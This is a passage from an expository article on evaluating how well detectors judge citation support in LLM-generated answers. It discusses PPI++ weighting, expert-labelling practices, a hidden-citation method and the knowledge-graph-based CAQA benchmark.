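*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adding a weight, calculated from the data, that sets how much the automatic labels count. A weight of zero uses only the expert labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. For GPT-4 Turbo in this example, the weight would be about 0.15, and the interval would be only a tenth of a point narrower than with expert labels alone. The method is therefore least helpful on material like ExpertQA's, where expert labels are hardest to get.

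The method has an advantage over the correction formulas for noisy labels, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes, because it doesn't require separate estimates of the detector's two error rates. In its basic form, however, the expert sample must come from the same pool as the other claims, and the detector must not have trained on that sample. ExpertQA's labels therefore could not safely correct a detector's figures for a new chatbot.

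Angelopoulos and colleagues also treat the expert labels as a gold standard. If the hospital's experts wrongly rejected a further 5% of claims, the corrected share would be about five points too high, and the interval would not reflect this error. The method moves the model's figure towards what experts would have said, so better expert labels are still necessary.

### Better labelling

Saving the evidence should come first, because it can't be done reliably later. Once a page changes or its link stops working, a second expert can't check the original label. A benchmark should keep the exact text the expert saw and, ideally, record which sentences the expert relied on. The detector can then be given the same text, rather than only an extract from a page the expert read in full.

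The TREC organisers made systems cite only from a fixed collection of about 113.5 million passages, so the judges and GPT-4o read the same text. Saving live web pages avoids that restriction, but copyright may prevent researchers from publishing the copies, and experts have to spend time marking the relevant sentences.

**Having several experts label each claim** would expose careless mistakes and differences in personal standards. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 94% of the time. Three labels per claim cost three times as much as one, but asking the third expert only when the first two disagree gives the same majority labels with an average of about 2.3 labels per claim.

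Even that would more than double the cost of a benchmark or halve its size. The TREC organisers faced a similar choice and judged only one citation per sentence to cover more questions. A cheaper option is to have a second expert label 300 randomly chosen claims. This would leave most mistakes in place but measure agreement to within about four points.

Claims that begin with "this" or "it" can be **rewritten to stand alone**. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, note that this often needs costly human work, so most researchers skip it. A model can do it cheaply but may change the meaning. On ExpertQA, GPT-4's rewrites barely affected detectors' scores. In a benchmark like ExpertQA, the person who asked the question is the best person to approve the new wording.

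**An "ambiguous" label** would distinguish forced guesses from firm verdicts. The TREC prompt instructed GPT-4o to use its "best judgment" if it was unsure, so its guesses look the same as its confident answers. "Partial support" does not mark uncertainty, because it means that the passage backs only part of the claim, and an expert can be certain of that. Tired labellers might use "ambiguous" to avoid hard claims, which would make the test easier. Asking them for a short explanation and the more likely verdict would discourage this, but each claim marked "ambiguous" would take longer to label.

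Publishing every vote, with a code for each labeller, takes almost no extra work once the votes have been collected. A majority label doesn't show whether the experts voted three to none or two to one. With the separate votes, other researchers can score detectors on claims the experts agreed on, find a labeller who applied the rules differently, or try another way of settling disagreements. Omar and colleagues point out that many existing datasets don't identify the labellers. In a very small field, even a coded list might reveal who an expert was, so some projects would have to withhold details such as country or job.

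### Hiding the citation

Xing and colleagues found a way to judge citations in context without rewriting anything. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write explanations of why 100 political claims were true or false, with numbered citations to short evidence passages. They then removed the citation to one passage and asked people which sentences should cite it.

One explanation concerned a rumour that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The hidden citation was to a passage saying that Facebook makes no such donations. Suppose only one sentence had cited that passage, and a labeller picks that sentence and one other. Precision is then 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A high F1 means that readers would put the citations where the model put them.

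Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each explanation, after pilot rounds with control questions. GPT-4's explanations reached an average F1 of 0.74 when it chose its own evidence and 0.63 when people chose it. Llama 2's reached 0.49 in both cases. When Xing and colleagues gave the workers' task to models, GPT-4 agreed with the workers fairly well, with an alpha of 0.65. The entailment model that Malaviya and colleagues used on ExpertQA had an alpha of only 0.34, perhaps because it judged each sentence without the rest of the explanation.

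In the hidden-citation task, workers have to find the sentence a passage belongs to, so they cannot simply approve the citation already there. But a correct match does not show that the passage supports the whole sentence. If a page gave the height of Mont Blanc as 4,087 metres and the sentence said 4,807, most people would still match the two. The method would therefore miss many of the small discrepancies that make support hard to judge. It also does not test whether a sentence is true. The workers were not experts. A specialist who compares a medical claim with its source can notice that the claim goes slightly too far, but the task gives them no way to record it.

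### Labels from a knowledge graph

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, produced labels without any human labelling. Their benchmark, CAQA, starts from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a film, the relation "directed by" and a person. Existing datasets supply questions, their answers and the formal queries that find those answers in the graph. The researchers extend many of the queries to make them more complex, then proceed as follows:

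1. They retrieve the facts that lead to the answer. These facts make up a "supportive" example.
2. They delete some of the necessary facts to make a "partially supportive" one.
3. They replace the answer with something else of the same type, such as another director, to make a "contradictory" one.
4. They take a similarly structured but unrelated set of facts to make an "irrelevant" one.
5. ChatGPT turns each set of facts into a passage of text and the answer into a full sentence.

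For example, the claim might be that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, while the passage says only that Ledger stars in the film. The label is "partially supportive" because the passage doesn't link Ledger to the character.

This gave Hu and colleagues 161,100 examples, including many in which the reader has to combine facts from several citations. Such cases are common in real answers and expensive for people to label. Without fine-tuning, all 25 detectors they tested had trouble with partial support. After fine-tuning on CAQA, most of the language models had an F1 above 90% in every category. These models also did better than purpose-built detectors on a separate dataset.

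CAQA's labels follow a fixed procedure that a model can learn. Fine-tuning barely helped on ExpertQA, whose labels follow no such procedure. A high score on CAQA is therefore weak evidence that a detector could handle an expert's question.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. In one published example, the claim is that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the passage says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. CAQA labels the passage "contradictory", but the film is a different work, so the passage does not conflict with the claim. The label would still count as correct in a test that only separates supported from unsupported claims. A more serious problem is that a knowledge graph holds facts such as who directed a film, but has no ready way to represent a claim that a treatment "may help some patients". Benchmarks need experts to judge whether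 a trial supports a claim like that.
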